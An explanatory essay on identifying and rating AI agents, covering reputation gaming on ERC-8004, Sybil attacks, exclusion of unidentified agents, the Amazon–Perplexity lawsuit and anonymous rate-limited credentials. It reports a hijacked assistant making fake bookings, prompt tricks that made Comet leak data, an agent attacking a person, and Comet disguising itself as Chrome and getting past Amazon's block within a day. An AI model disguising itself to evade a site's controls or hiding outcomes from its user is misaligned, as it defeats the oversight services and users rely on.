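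Chan and colleagues also say that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive. For the forty bookings, an investigator could ask whether the deployer's log shows Hanna's instance sending them, what the assistant had read just before, whether Hanna confirmed anything, and who stood to gain. If weak safeguards let the hijacker in, the deployer may prefer to blame Hanna, so someone independent should be able to check the log. A person who runs their own agent is in a worse position because they may have the only log, and an investigator may suspect them of editing it.

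Hanna also needs a way to appeal to someone who can restore the ID. The hotel has to act before the appeal is decided, because bookings keep arriving, but it could suspend only the dangerous actions. It could refuse bookings from `k7f2` and still let the assistant check prices. That would limit the damage from a real hijack, and it would harm Hanna much less than a full suspension if the hotel is wrong.

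## Can a reputation attached to an ID be gamed?

If the Dublin hotel added the forty fake bookings to an incident record linked to the ID, a hotel in Cork could check the record before accepting a booking from `k7f2`. The record might also hold good ratings from shops and hotels. A service could use the record to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar agent, and users would have a reason to keep their agents from causing incidents.

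Chan and colleagues would start with a record of incidents for each AI system, and add records for individual instances if instances start lasting longer. A reputation is of little use for a chat session that ends after ten minutes, but an assistant that works for Hanna for years could build one.

### Why agents strain a reputation system

A reputation is informative only if the agent that earned it is the same one people deal with later and its owner can't easily get rid of a bad reputation, and both conditions are difficult to meet with AI agents.

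Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models at negligible cost and run swarms of clones to evade reputation systems.

It is also unclear whether a copy should inherit the original's record. Suppose an assistant has made 300 good bookings and its user starts ten copies. If the copies share the record, all ten have a reputation that only the original earned. If they don't, someone who moves their assistant to a new computer may lose the record they earned. Users can also escape a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new chat.

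Finally, an agent can change while its ID stays the same. Ramil and colleagues describe an owner who earns a high rating with one model and then secretly swaps in a malicious one. Suzuki (2026) points out in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* that a registry entry typically identifies a card describing the agent, not the computation behind it. Suzuki built an agent whose weights derive from its private key, so that a blockchain rejects any substitute model. This worked for a network with 416 weights, whereas large language models have billions. The method also wouldn't reveal that a user had given the same model new instructions.

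### One attacker with many names

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved in 2002 that without a trusted authority to vouch for who is who, one party can pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions. A computer that receives only messages can't see how many machines sent them. It can set each sender a task that one machine couldn't do twice at once, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit, but this has several weaknesses:

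- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that is a phone, someone who rents 5,000 times a phone's computing power can pass as 5,000 agents.
- Everyone has to solve their puzzles at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves one, reuses the machine for the next, and can create any number of identities.
- Vouching doesn't help. If three accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for unlimited others.
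- Members who vouch also have to test newcomers simultaneously. If 3,000 honest members test at different times and three vouchers are enough, even an attacker with one weak machine can obtain 1,000 identities.

The proof concerns open networks, so it doesn't apply to registries like Visa's for agents, where Visa decides who gets in. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes, an issuer must still make sure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for doing so. A deployer that issues an ID for every chat session, for example, lets each user get as many IDs as they like, though it knows which ones belong to the same account.

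### The price of a fresh start

Even honest people suffer when anyone can take a new name for free. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large group whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see each name's past actions. In every round, a share α of the members leave and newcomers replace them.

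When names are permanent, members can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate for a round with anyone who has just cheated. If new names are free, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Established members can still discourage cheating by taking advantage of newcomers some of the time, which makes a fresh start unattractive. If a fraction α of members leaves each round, the average gain per round then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The group loses about 5% of its possible gain if a tenth of the members leave each round, and 11% if a fifth leave.

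Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. For instance, the group might distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. But in a large group, somebody cheats in almost every round, even if only by mistake, so newcomers would still be distrusted nearly all the time.

A simplified version of their argument works in pounds. Suppose someone can gain *g* by cheating once and then starting again under a new ID. This is unprofitable only if

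*f* + *n* ≥ *g*

where *f* is the price of a new ID and *n* is what its owner loses as a newcomer, before services trust the new ID as much as the old one. If *g* is £500 and an ID costs £1, newcomers have to lose at least £499. They might lose it through higher prices, refused orders or unfavourable terms.

Services can't tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer, so they have to impose the £499 penalty on both. If the penalty works, cheats stay away and only honest newcomers pay it. For Hanna, whose assistant might make 500 purchases over five years, that is about £1 per purchase. Someone who wants an agent for a single holiday would pay the full £499 for that one trip, so they would do better to book it themselves.

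Even a £499 newcomer penalty may not be enough. If only half of all cheating is recorded, a cheat needs a new ID only half the time, so the penalty has to rise to £999. Someone who takes the £500 and never comes back doesn't need a new ID.

Software also makes some penalties on new IDs easy to avoid. A six-month waiting period would put off most people, but a scammer could register 1,000 agents in January for £1,000 and have 1,000 six-month-old IDs in July. The scammer could also buy an established ID. If one sells for £50, starting again with a trusted ID costs £50, however badly services treat newcomers.

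Charging £500 for every ID would satisfy the condition without requiring services to distrust newcomers. But Friedman and Resnick show that a fee can keep out people with little money and still be too low to deter the richest cheats. A refundable deposit takes less from honest newcomers. If services hold £499 for six months and interest rates are 5%, an honest newcomer loses about £12 in interest, while a cheat loses the whole deposit.

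Somebody then has to decide who has cheated. In the online discussion of ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, one contributor wanted every agent to put up a stake, so that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand times the capital. Another objected that a stake without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses.

### What happened when anyone could register and rate agents

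ERC-8004 is the largest public test of these ideas so far. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links to a file with its name, description and contact addresses. The owner can transfer the registration to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks, for example by somebody who reruns the agent's work.

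Under the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), only clients whom an agent had authorised could rate it. A later version (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this rule but warned that "Sybil attacks are still possible" and could inflate the reputation of fake agents. Other developers were expected to build systems for rating the reviewers. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the authorisation rule. Anyone can now rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, and an owner can get around that restriction by opening another wallet.

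Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that people registered the first 10,000 agents in under eight hours. Ten owners held 51% of them, and only 72 had a description that Liu could retrieve and read. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 agent registrations and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks by 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the registrations but 2% of the ratings, so a large number of registered agents is poor evidence that anyone is using them.

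The most detailed study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined three networks up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
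| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. Two strangers may have withdrawn money from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove that the wallets have the same owner, and the true share of fake reviewers could be lower than the share flagged. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of separate customers.

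The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. The median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, and an agent with 20 ratings that average 70 would need 40, which would cost about $0.11 on Base.

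The stakes were also small, since the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether manipulated scores had cost anybody money. They also found no working validation registry on any of the three networks, so the part of the standard that might have caught bad work was missing.

The standard's plain average was never intended to serve as a trust score, and other companies can calculate better ones. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* ignores ratings outside the range from 0 to 100 and tells users to disregard the score of an agent with fewer than five ratings or checks. It also gives a score of 0 to any agent with no ratings or checks, which is the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick predicted.

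Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Requiring this evidence would stop the simplest fake reviews, but an owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet, post a positive review and lose only the transaction fees.

### Who may write to the record?

A rival can use the same cheap ratings to ruin an agent's reputation. If hotels stop accepting an assistant after five complaints, those complaints would cost the rival less than two cents at the median price on Base. If a deployer shuts agents down after repeated complaints, a rival might also get a working agent switched off for a while.

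If this happened to Hanna, she could abandon `k7f2` and start again, but she would pay £1 for the new ID and lose £499 as a newcomer. This penalty for starting again deters cheats, but it also makes false complaints more damaging because their victims can't escape them cheaply.

How easily people can file false complaints depends on who may write to the record.

| Who may write | How someone could abuse the rule |
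|---|---|
| Anyone | A rival complains from hundreds of wallets |
| Clients whom the agent has authorised | The owner authorises friends and leaves out likely critics |
| Customers with a receipt | A rival makes a few small purchases, then complains |
| The deployer | It leaves out incidents that would embarrass it |
| An independent body that hears both sides | A rival swamps it with complaints, so real ones wait |

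Requiring a receipt with each complaint seems sensible for shopping, because a false complaint then costs at least the price of a purchase. But it would be a bad rule for agents that contact people. Scott Shambaugh never bought anything from the agent that attacked him, and someone who gets a scam call has no receipt either. Complaints like theirs need some other check, such as the telephone company's record of the call.

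Genuine customers may also withhold complaints, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because they feared getting the same in return. After one deal went wrong, a seller sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave negative feedback.

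Correcting a false complaint can also be hard. Under ERC-8004, only the reviewer can withdraw a rating, and it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, so the accused owner can answer a complaint but not remove it. One part of Quicknode's score falls as the share of withdrawn ratings rises, so even a rival's retraction lowers that part of the agent's score.

A service that keeps incident records could reduce the damage by telling the user about each complaint and giving it little weight until somebody has checked it. The service would still have to act quickly on serious complaints. For example, it might limit an agent's spending for a day after a credible fraud report, but wait for the user's reply before adding the report to the permanent record.

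### A lasting record joins a person's agents together

Tying every ID to one verified person is the obvious way to make new names hard to get. Xiong and colleagues want to limit influence by principal rather than by wallet address, by grouping reviewers who share a source of funds or a confirmed identity. Cheats would then keep their bad records when they switched to a new agent, unless they borrowed or bought someone else's identity. Services could treat newcomers better, because few of them would be cheats returning under new names.

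A shared reputation requires somebody to know which agents belong to the same person. If Hanna uses one agent to ask about medicines and another to negotiate with her landlord, a shared reputation would connect the two. Grouping wallets by their source of funds can also link her agents, without her permission.

China's system makes the opposite choice, so suppliers can't see that Chen's agents share an owner. Once Chen has passed the face check, each further agent needs only a linkage step, which He and colleagues call an intentional counterweight to how easy agents are to create, though it is a light one. If a supplier blocks Chen's agent for not paying, he can link another and order again, unless an authority has his credentials revoked.

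A reputation system also can't distinguish someone who changes ID to escape a bad record from someone who changes it for privacy. If Hanna replaced her assistant's ID every month to stop shops from building a profile of her, she would pay for 12 new IDs and 12 newcomer penalties a year, a total of £6,000.

Attaching the reputation to the deployer or product avoids much of this. Hotels could learn that a travel assistant often books the wrong dates without learning anything about Hanna. There are also fewer deployers than instances, and it costs much more to set up a convincing new company than to start a new chat session. This works well for faulty products, but a dishonest user could hide among a good deployer's honest customers, and a self-hosted agent has no deployer whose reputation is at stake. For those cases, Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person a single nameless identifier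 for each setting. Hotels could then share a record of Hanna's bookings, but her pharmacy couldn't connect it to her.

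## Who is shut out when services demand an ID?

Hanna's deployer can give her assistant an ID without her having to do anything. Her neighbour Idris has no deployer because he runs a self-hosted agent on his computer at home. It reads his post and bank statements, and he doesn't want a company to see them. If the railway company starts refusing agents without an ID, Idris will have to find somebody to issue one, switch to an agent run by a deployer, or buy his tickets himself.

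If a ticket website refuses an AI agent, one user might spend five minutes buying the ticket by hand. But for someone who is blind, or whose hands shake too much to use a mouse, an agent may be the only practical way to use the website, so refusing the agent comes close to refusing that person service.

### How an optional ID becomes necessary

A service can pressure users to get IDs for their agents without banning agents that lack them. It can slow unidentified agents down, charge more for their access, or reserve its best tools for agents that show an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could build the ID check into plugins, the software that lets an AI system use a service directly instead of clicking through its web pages. They also think large companies could strongly pressure users by dealing less with agents that have no ID.

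The pressure to identify an agent can be strong even when few services require it, because one refusal can block a whole errand. Suppose an errand involves five services, and one service in ten refuses unidentified agents. If the refusals are independent, Idris's agent can finish 0.9⁵, or 59%, of such errands. If three services in ten refuse, it can finish only 17%.

Agents without IDs also look more suspicious as other agents get them. Suppose 1,000 agents have no ID and ten of them belong to scammers. If 900 of the honest users' agents then get IDs, the scammers' share of the agents without IDs rises from 1% to 10%. Services now have more reason to refuse Idris's agent, although neither he nor the scammers have changed what they do.

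Agents may add to this pressure by refusing to deal with agents that lack IDs. Chan and colleagues imagine a future in which most digital interactions are between AI systems, and users prefer their assistants to deal only with agents that present IDs. An agent without one could be at a severe disadvantage, and its user "may have no choice but to submit" to the tracking and other harms that IDs make possible. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether such a separate channel for trusted agents would be good or bad overall, since agents that can rely on each other may also get more done.

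Encrypted web connections spread in much the same way. No central authority enforced them, but browsers began to warn people about sites without a certificate. That pressure was fairly benign because a website's certificate reveals little about its visitors, whereas an agent's ID can reveal a lot about its user.

### Free certificates for self-hosted agents

Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could lose access to services, or have to use a deployer, unless IDs are easy to get. They suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free certificates to websites. It could work with the software people use to run agents, though they leave the practical details to others.

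Much of the model would also work for Idris, who has his own internet domain for email. His software could create a key pair, publish the public key on the domain, and ask an authority to check that it is there. He wouldn't have to pay a fee or be interviewed. Under the draft standard for signed web requests, he could also publish the key in a directory of his own.

Most people don't have a domain, so the authority would have to check that they control something else, such as a phone number or a GitHub account. The telephone company or GitHub could then cut off the agent by closing the account.

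A personal domain also makes an agent easier for websites to track. Idris runs his agent at home to keep his affairs private, but the key directory on his domain has only one user, so every signed request identifies his household's agent. If he used a deployer whose customers share a signing key, websites couldn't tell him apart from the other customers.

The larger problem is that a certificate proves control of a key, not good conduct. This is often enough on the web, because visitors mainly need to know that they have reached the right domain. But a hotel wants to know whether an agent will honour its bookings, and a scammer can get a free certificate as easily as Idris can.

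Other issuers could vouch for more, but each has a limited view:

- The maker of the agent software can sign the version it released, but Idris can change the code afterwards.
- A company that rents out servers knows who pays the bill, but only for agents that run on its machines.
- A bank that has checked Idris's identity could confirm that a verified person stands behind the agent, without giving his name. It couldn't confirm that the agent works properly.
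- An auditor could test the agent. If an audit costs £50,000, a deployer with a million customers pays 5p for each, while Idris pays the full £50,000.

Free IDs also make services warier of newcomers, because a cheat can return under a new one. Idris would get his ID at once, but few services would trust it. He might do better to offer the hotel full payment in advance, which protects it against a no-show even if it doesn't trust his agent.

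### Who decides which agents to trust?

Several kinds of organisation can decide whether to recognise an agent's ID, and they differ in how much a refusal costs the user.

| Who decides | What a refused agent loses | What its user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A card network | Agent payments with that network's cards | Pay in person or use another method |
| A company that delivers and protects websites | Access to many sites at once, if their owners follow its advice | Visit those sites without the agent |
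| A large shop or platform | Access to that platform | Go to a competitor, if there is a good one |
| A state agency | Every service that demands its credential | Use services that don't demand it |

The card networks' schemes seem designed for companies. Idris is a private individual, so he probably couldn't supply all the business details that Visa's registry requires. He has a valid Visa card, but his agent might have no approved way to use it.

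Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai check agents' signatures for websites. Supporters of an open web object because anyone has traditionally been able to write a program that reads web pages without asking permission. If a few companies each keep a list of trusted agents, a new developer needs their approval before its agents can use much of the web. These companies may also have a commercial interest in who gets approved. Cloudflare, for example, offers tools to agent developers as well as protection to websites.

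The companies can reply that the signature method is open, anyone can create a key, and website owners, such as Akamai's customers, have the final say. Websites also need some defence against the millions of requests that misuse the names of well-known agents.

This is a good reply to the objection that signatures themselves close the web, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the lists. A small shop owner is unlikely to review hundreds of agents, and if she keeps the default settings, whoever chose them has decided for her. A developer whose agent is missing from the list needs to know why and have someone to appeal to.

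### Amazon and the Comet browser

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity shows what can happen when a large shop insists on identification. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Comet sent Amazon the same browser name as Google Chrome, so its requests looked like a human shopper's. Amazon said its engineers spent significant time working out how to tell Comet's requests from those of people using Chrome. It put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity had released an update that got past it.

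Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity's chief executive in October that it requires all AI agents to "act transparently" in its store, and that Perplexity had refused to do so. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

According to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*, Perplexity answered that an assistant acting on a user's instructions has that user's permissions. On this view, if Hanna may shop at Amazon, her assistant may too, and it doesn't have to identify itself. Customer Experience Dive reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of rejecting people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant".

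The comparison with a human assistant only partly supports Perplexity's position. A person who shops for an employer doesn't usually have to say so, but a shop may ask who they are and may ask them to leave.

The courts have so far mostly sided with Perplexity:

- On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to make purchases on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later.
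- On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges threw the order out.
- On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed Amazon with its help and Perplexity had not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

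This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Facebook won. In that earlier case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the same court held that a platform may revoke another company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the two computer laws and the facts before them, so it did not establish a right to use an unidentified agent. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that those terms require agents to identify themselves.

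That could move the dispute from the company that makes the agent to the person who uses it. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could get into legal trouble if they don't check every site's terms before sending an agent there. He also sees why the law might support a site that has clearly told an agent to stay away, since sites need to fend off attacks. But he expects sites to claim more control than they need.

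*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, supported Perplexity. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon.

Amazon has since changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to as customers.

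### Would an honest agent get in?

The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes three objections in Amazon's complaint about Comet: security flaws that threaten the user, the loss of Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and Comet's disguise as Chrome. An ID would deal with the disguise. It would also help with security, because Amazon could block a version of Comet with a known flaw and then allow the repaired version. Security researchers had found several ways to trick Comet into leaking private data, so the security concern has support outside Amazon's complaint.

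Amazon's interest in the personalised shopping experience is partly commercial. It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. Advertisers pay for views by people, so Amazon has to filter out views by agents before it bills advertisers. According to PPC Land, Comet also doesn't show its users the sponsored products. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

An ID makes it easier for a service to refuse an agent for any of these reasons. Comet had no ID, so Amazon had to study its traffic and build a barrier, which Perplexity got around within a day. If every Comet request carried a valid signature, Amazon could block them all with one rule. TechCrunch points out that if Perplexity identified Comet as Amazon asked, Amazon could then shut it out.

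Amazon's statement about Muse supports this concern. The company wants outside agents to operate openly and to respect a business's decision not to deal with them. It compares them to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement to take orders for it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, and Meta declined. So an ID alone would probably not have given Muse access. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

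One way to tell whether a shop refuses AI agents to protect its customers or for commercial reasons is to check what it requires of them. A shop that publishes security requirements and admits every agent that meets them is probably protecting its customers. Protection is unlikely to be the whole reason if the shop refuses all outside agents, however secure, and promotes its own.

A shop that refuses to sell to AI agents isn't necessarily wrong. A small bookshop may prefer to sell only to people, and anyone it turns away can shop elsewhere. Refusal matters more when the shop is so large that customers have no good alternative. Perplexity has accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. Most shops seem to want agents' business, though. In September 2025, the managing director of PSE Consulting said that almost all the merchants the firm spoke to were very keen to work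 with agents, and PPC Land describes Amazon as the main exception.

A developer could sensibly have an agent show its ID at shops that welcome agents and pose as an ordinary Chrome browser at the rest, which would defeat much of the purpose of IDs.

### Customers refused for other people's fraud

Services can also use an ID to refuse particular kinds of people. Chan and colleagues warn that confounders could make this unfair. A confounder is a third factor that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other.

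Suppose an ID includes the language a user speaks to the agent, and a shop compares Polish speakers with English speakers. In both language groups in this made-up example, 2% of people with new accounts commit fraud, compared with 0.2% of people with older accounts. A larger share of the Polish speakers have recently moved to the country, so a larger share of them have new accounts.

| Per 1,000 users | Polish speakers | English speakers |
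|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 500 | 100 |
| Older accounts | 500 | 900 |
| People who commit fraud | 11 | About 4 |

A shop that looks only at language finds nearly three times as much fraud among Polish speakers as among English speakers. If it refuses Polish speakers' agents, it stops 11 fraudsters and turns away 989 honest customers. Of those honest customers, 499 have older accounts, and Polish speakers with older accounts commit fraud at the same rate as English speakers with older accounts.

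The shop could check the account's age instead. This would be more accurate, but the ID would have to include another fact about the user, so correcting one unfair rule can create pressure to collect more personal data. The new rule would also turn away 490 honest Polish speakers with new accounts, who may not have older ones.

A real signal can often mislead, as with the grades American telephone companies give calls. In the TransNexus figures, the lowest grade, C, does predict robocalls, but if a company blocked every call graded C, 92% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls. Calls from abroad can get a C, so the company might block a woman in Lagos calling her mother in Chicago.

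These figures count calls rather than people and aren't broken down by nationality or income, so they can't show which groups would lose most from such a rule. But they show that even the nearly fivefold difference in risk between a C and an A can be a poor reason to refuse everyone in the riskier group. A service could ask the agents it doubts for a deposit or a fresh confirmation from the user, which would burden an honest customer much less than a refusal.

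Refusals based on a bad rule may also hide the evidence against it. If a shop never sells to agents acting for Polish speakers, it never learns that nearly all of these customers would have paid. The customers may not know they were refused, because their agents can buy the same kettle elsewhere for slightly more and report only that the job is done.

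## Can an agent be accountable without being tracked?

Because Hanna's assistant shows `k7f2` everywhere, a pharmacy, a debt charity and a railway company can pool what they know about her. A hotel that wants protection from fake bookings needs only a way to stop an agent that misbehaves and, if the loss is serious, a way for somebody to find the person responsible. The table lists five designs that offer one or both without a permanent identifier, roughly from weakest to strongest.

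| Design | What the hotel learns | Who can trace the agent | What stops abuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived identifier | What the agent did on one errand | The deployer | The deployer acts on complaints | The deployer still sees everything |
| Pairwise pseudonym | All the agent's dealings with this hotel | Whoever keeps the list of pseudonyms | The hotel bans the pseudonym | Somebody has to ration pseudonyms |
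| Selective disclosure | The facts the agent shows | The issuer, if it can recognise its signature | The hotel refuses agents that lack a fact | Somebody has to vouch for each fact |
| Anonymous rate-limited credential | That the agent is within its limit | Nobody, from the credential alone | The hotel refuses requests over the limit | The hotel can't punish abuse it discovers late |
| Personhood credential lent to an agent | That a real person stands behind the agent | Nobody, unless the issuer keeps a sealed link | Each person gets one allowance | Everyone has to pass an identity check |

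### Changing the identifier

A deployer can give Hanna's assistant a new random string for each errand and record which customer had it. If the hotel complains about `p4w9`, the deployer can look up the customer. This needs no new cryptography. Changing the string for each errand works better than changing it daily, because Hanna may book a room on Monday and need the same string to change the booking on Thursday. But the hotel won't recognise her assistant on the next errand, so it has to trust the deployer to deal with customers who misuse their assistants. And if Idris's self-hosted agent changes its string, nobody keeps a record of who had it.

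A pairwise pseudonym lets the hotel recognise a returning agent. The assistant's software can compute one by hashing a secret together with the hotel's web address. The hotel might always see `m3x8`, and the pharmacy `t9c1`. Without the secret, neither can tell that the two strings belong to the same agent. The hotel can ban `m3x8`, but the ban works only if Hanna can't easily get a new secret, so the deployer would have to allow only one secret per account.

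Someone also has to decide what counts as one service. Suppose 900 restaurants take bookings through the same platform. If the platform receives a single pseudonym for Hanna, it can link her bookings at all 900. If each restaurant receives a different pseudonym for her, the platform can't detect that the same customer has failed to turn up at twenty of them.

Selective disclosure lets the assistant show only some of the facts attached to an identifier. The hotel might ask only for proof that the assistant checks with its user before spending more than £100. However, the signature on a credential can also work as an identifier. If the assistant shows the same signed credential to the hotel and the pharmacy, they can match the signatures even though every fact about Hanna is hidden. The issuer can prevent this by giving the assistant 50 copies, each with a different signature, to use once each.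 Alternatively, the assistant can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the hotel that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature.

A certificate can still help identify a user if the fact it proves is rare. If only twelve assistants in Leeds have a certificate for helping people with a particular disability, an assistant that shows it reveals that its user is one of twelve. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft design for websites, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) likewise warn that privacy gets worse as the conditions for access become more specific.

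Hanna also can't approve every disclosure herself. He et al. doubt that this is practical for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. She would have to set rules in advance, such as never disclosing anything about her health. Software other than the language model should enforce these rules, because text on a web page might cause the model to reveal more than they allow.

### Ten calls a day

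Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed a way to limit each agent without recognising it. When a website detects an attack from an AI company's servers, it often blocks all requests from them, including those of honest customers. A signature that identifies the AI company doesn't help the website tell attackers from honest customers, and Cloudflare considers extending such signatures to individual users an unacceptable privacy risk.

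Suppose a telephone service wants to allow each of the deployer's customers ten calls a day. One of the methods Cloudflare considered is the anonymous rate-limited credential, or ARC. In the version that Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify, it would work like this:

1. **Issue.** Hanna logs in to her deployer, which confirms to the issuer that she is due a credential. Her assistant generates a secret number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer. The issuer certifies the disguised number with its private key, and the assistant removes the disguise. The issuer never learns the secret.
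2. **Present.** For its first call on Tuesday, the assistant computes a tag from the secret, a count (starting at 0) and a public label, such as "calls, 8 December". It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has certified the secret, that the count is between 0 and 9, and that the tag was computed correctly. The telephone service sees neither the secret nor the count.
3. **Check.** If the proof is valid and the tag is new, the service connects the call and stores the tag.
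4. **Refuse.** The counts from 0 to 9 give ten different tags. For an eleventh call, the assistant would have to reuse a count, which produces a tag the service has already stored, or use 10, for which it can't produce a valid proof.

The tag is

*t* = (*k* + *n*)⁻¹ · H(label)

where *k* is the secret, *n* is the count and H turns the label into a point on an elliptic curve. On Wednesday the label changes, so Hanna's assistant gets ten new tags with no visible relation to Tuesday's.

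If 700 customers' assistants make 2,000 calls on Tuesday, the telephone service has 2,000 tags. It knows that no credential produced more than ten of them, but it can't tell from the tags which calls came from the same assistant.

The scheme requires little computation. Cloudflare measured 1.35 milliseconds for an issuer to create one credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens. The later version described here needs a longer proof to hide the count. With a limit of ten, its formula gives about 860 bytes per call, which is much smaller than the call itself.

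The limit's effectiveness depends on what a credential costs. If each one comes with a £20 monthly subscription, a caller pays at least 6.7p for each of the 300 calls it allows in a month. That would stop an advertiser who earns 2p per call, but not a scammer who earns 25p per call by taking £500 from one person in every 2,000, and who can therefore afford 500 subscriptions. The limit also applies separately at each service that uses its own label, so someone with accounts at five telephone services could make 50 calls a day.

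### Why a standards group dropped ARC

Nobody can revoke an ARC credential once it has been issued, a weakness Cloudflare pointed out from the start. If Hanna's assistant makes an obvious scam call in the morning, it can still make nine more that day.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) avoid this by working like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. For each request, the assistant proves that it has enough credit and hands in its credential, and the service returns a new one with a lower balance. The service can deduct more for suspicious behaviour, or end the assistant's access by returning nothing. The drawbacks are larger messages (1,867 bytes in Cloudflare's test) and having to wait for each new credential before making the next request. Five sub-agents therefore couldn't use the same credential to phone five restaurants at once.

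ARC's other weakness led the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, to stop developing it. An IETF working group began the work in February 2026 and stopped on 22 July because it couldn't find an attractive version that would stay private against quantum computers, according to the published history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

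Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* how someone who has stored the tags could use a quantum computer to recover *k* + *n* from each one. With a limit of ten, tags from the same credential give numbers less than ten apart, while numbers from different credentials are almost never that close. An attacker could save Hanna's tags now and link her calls years later. A quantum computer could also forge ACT credentials, but it couldn't link the ones people had already used. This weakness is less harmful to privacy than linkable tags, because services can replace a scheme that attackers have learned to forge, but can't make old records private again.

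The other schemes are at different stages:

- **Single-use tokens** are an IETF standard called Privacy Pass, and several companies use them. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple uses them to admit people to its private AI servers without linking their requests to their identity, and the search engine Kagi uses them for private searches.
- **ACT** is a draft by individual researchers, Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*. A presentation by Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it as a way to limit AI agents' requests.
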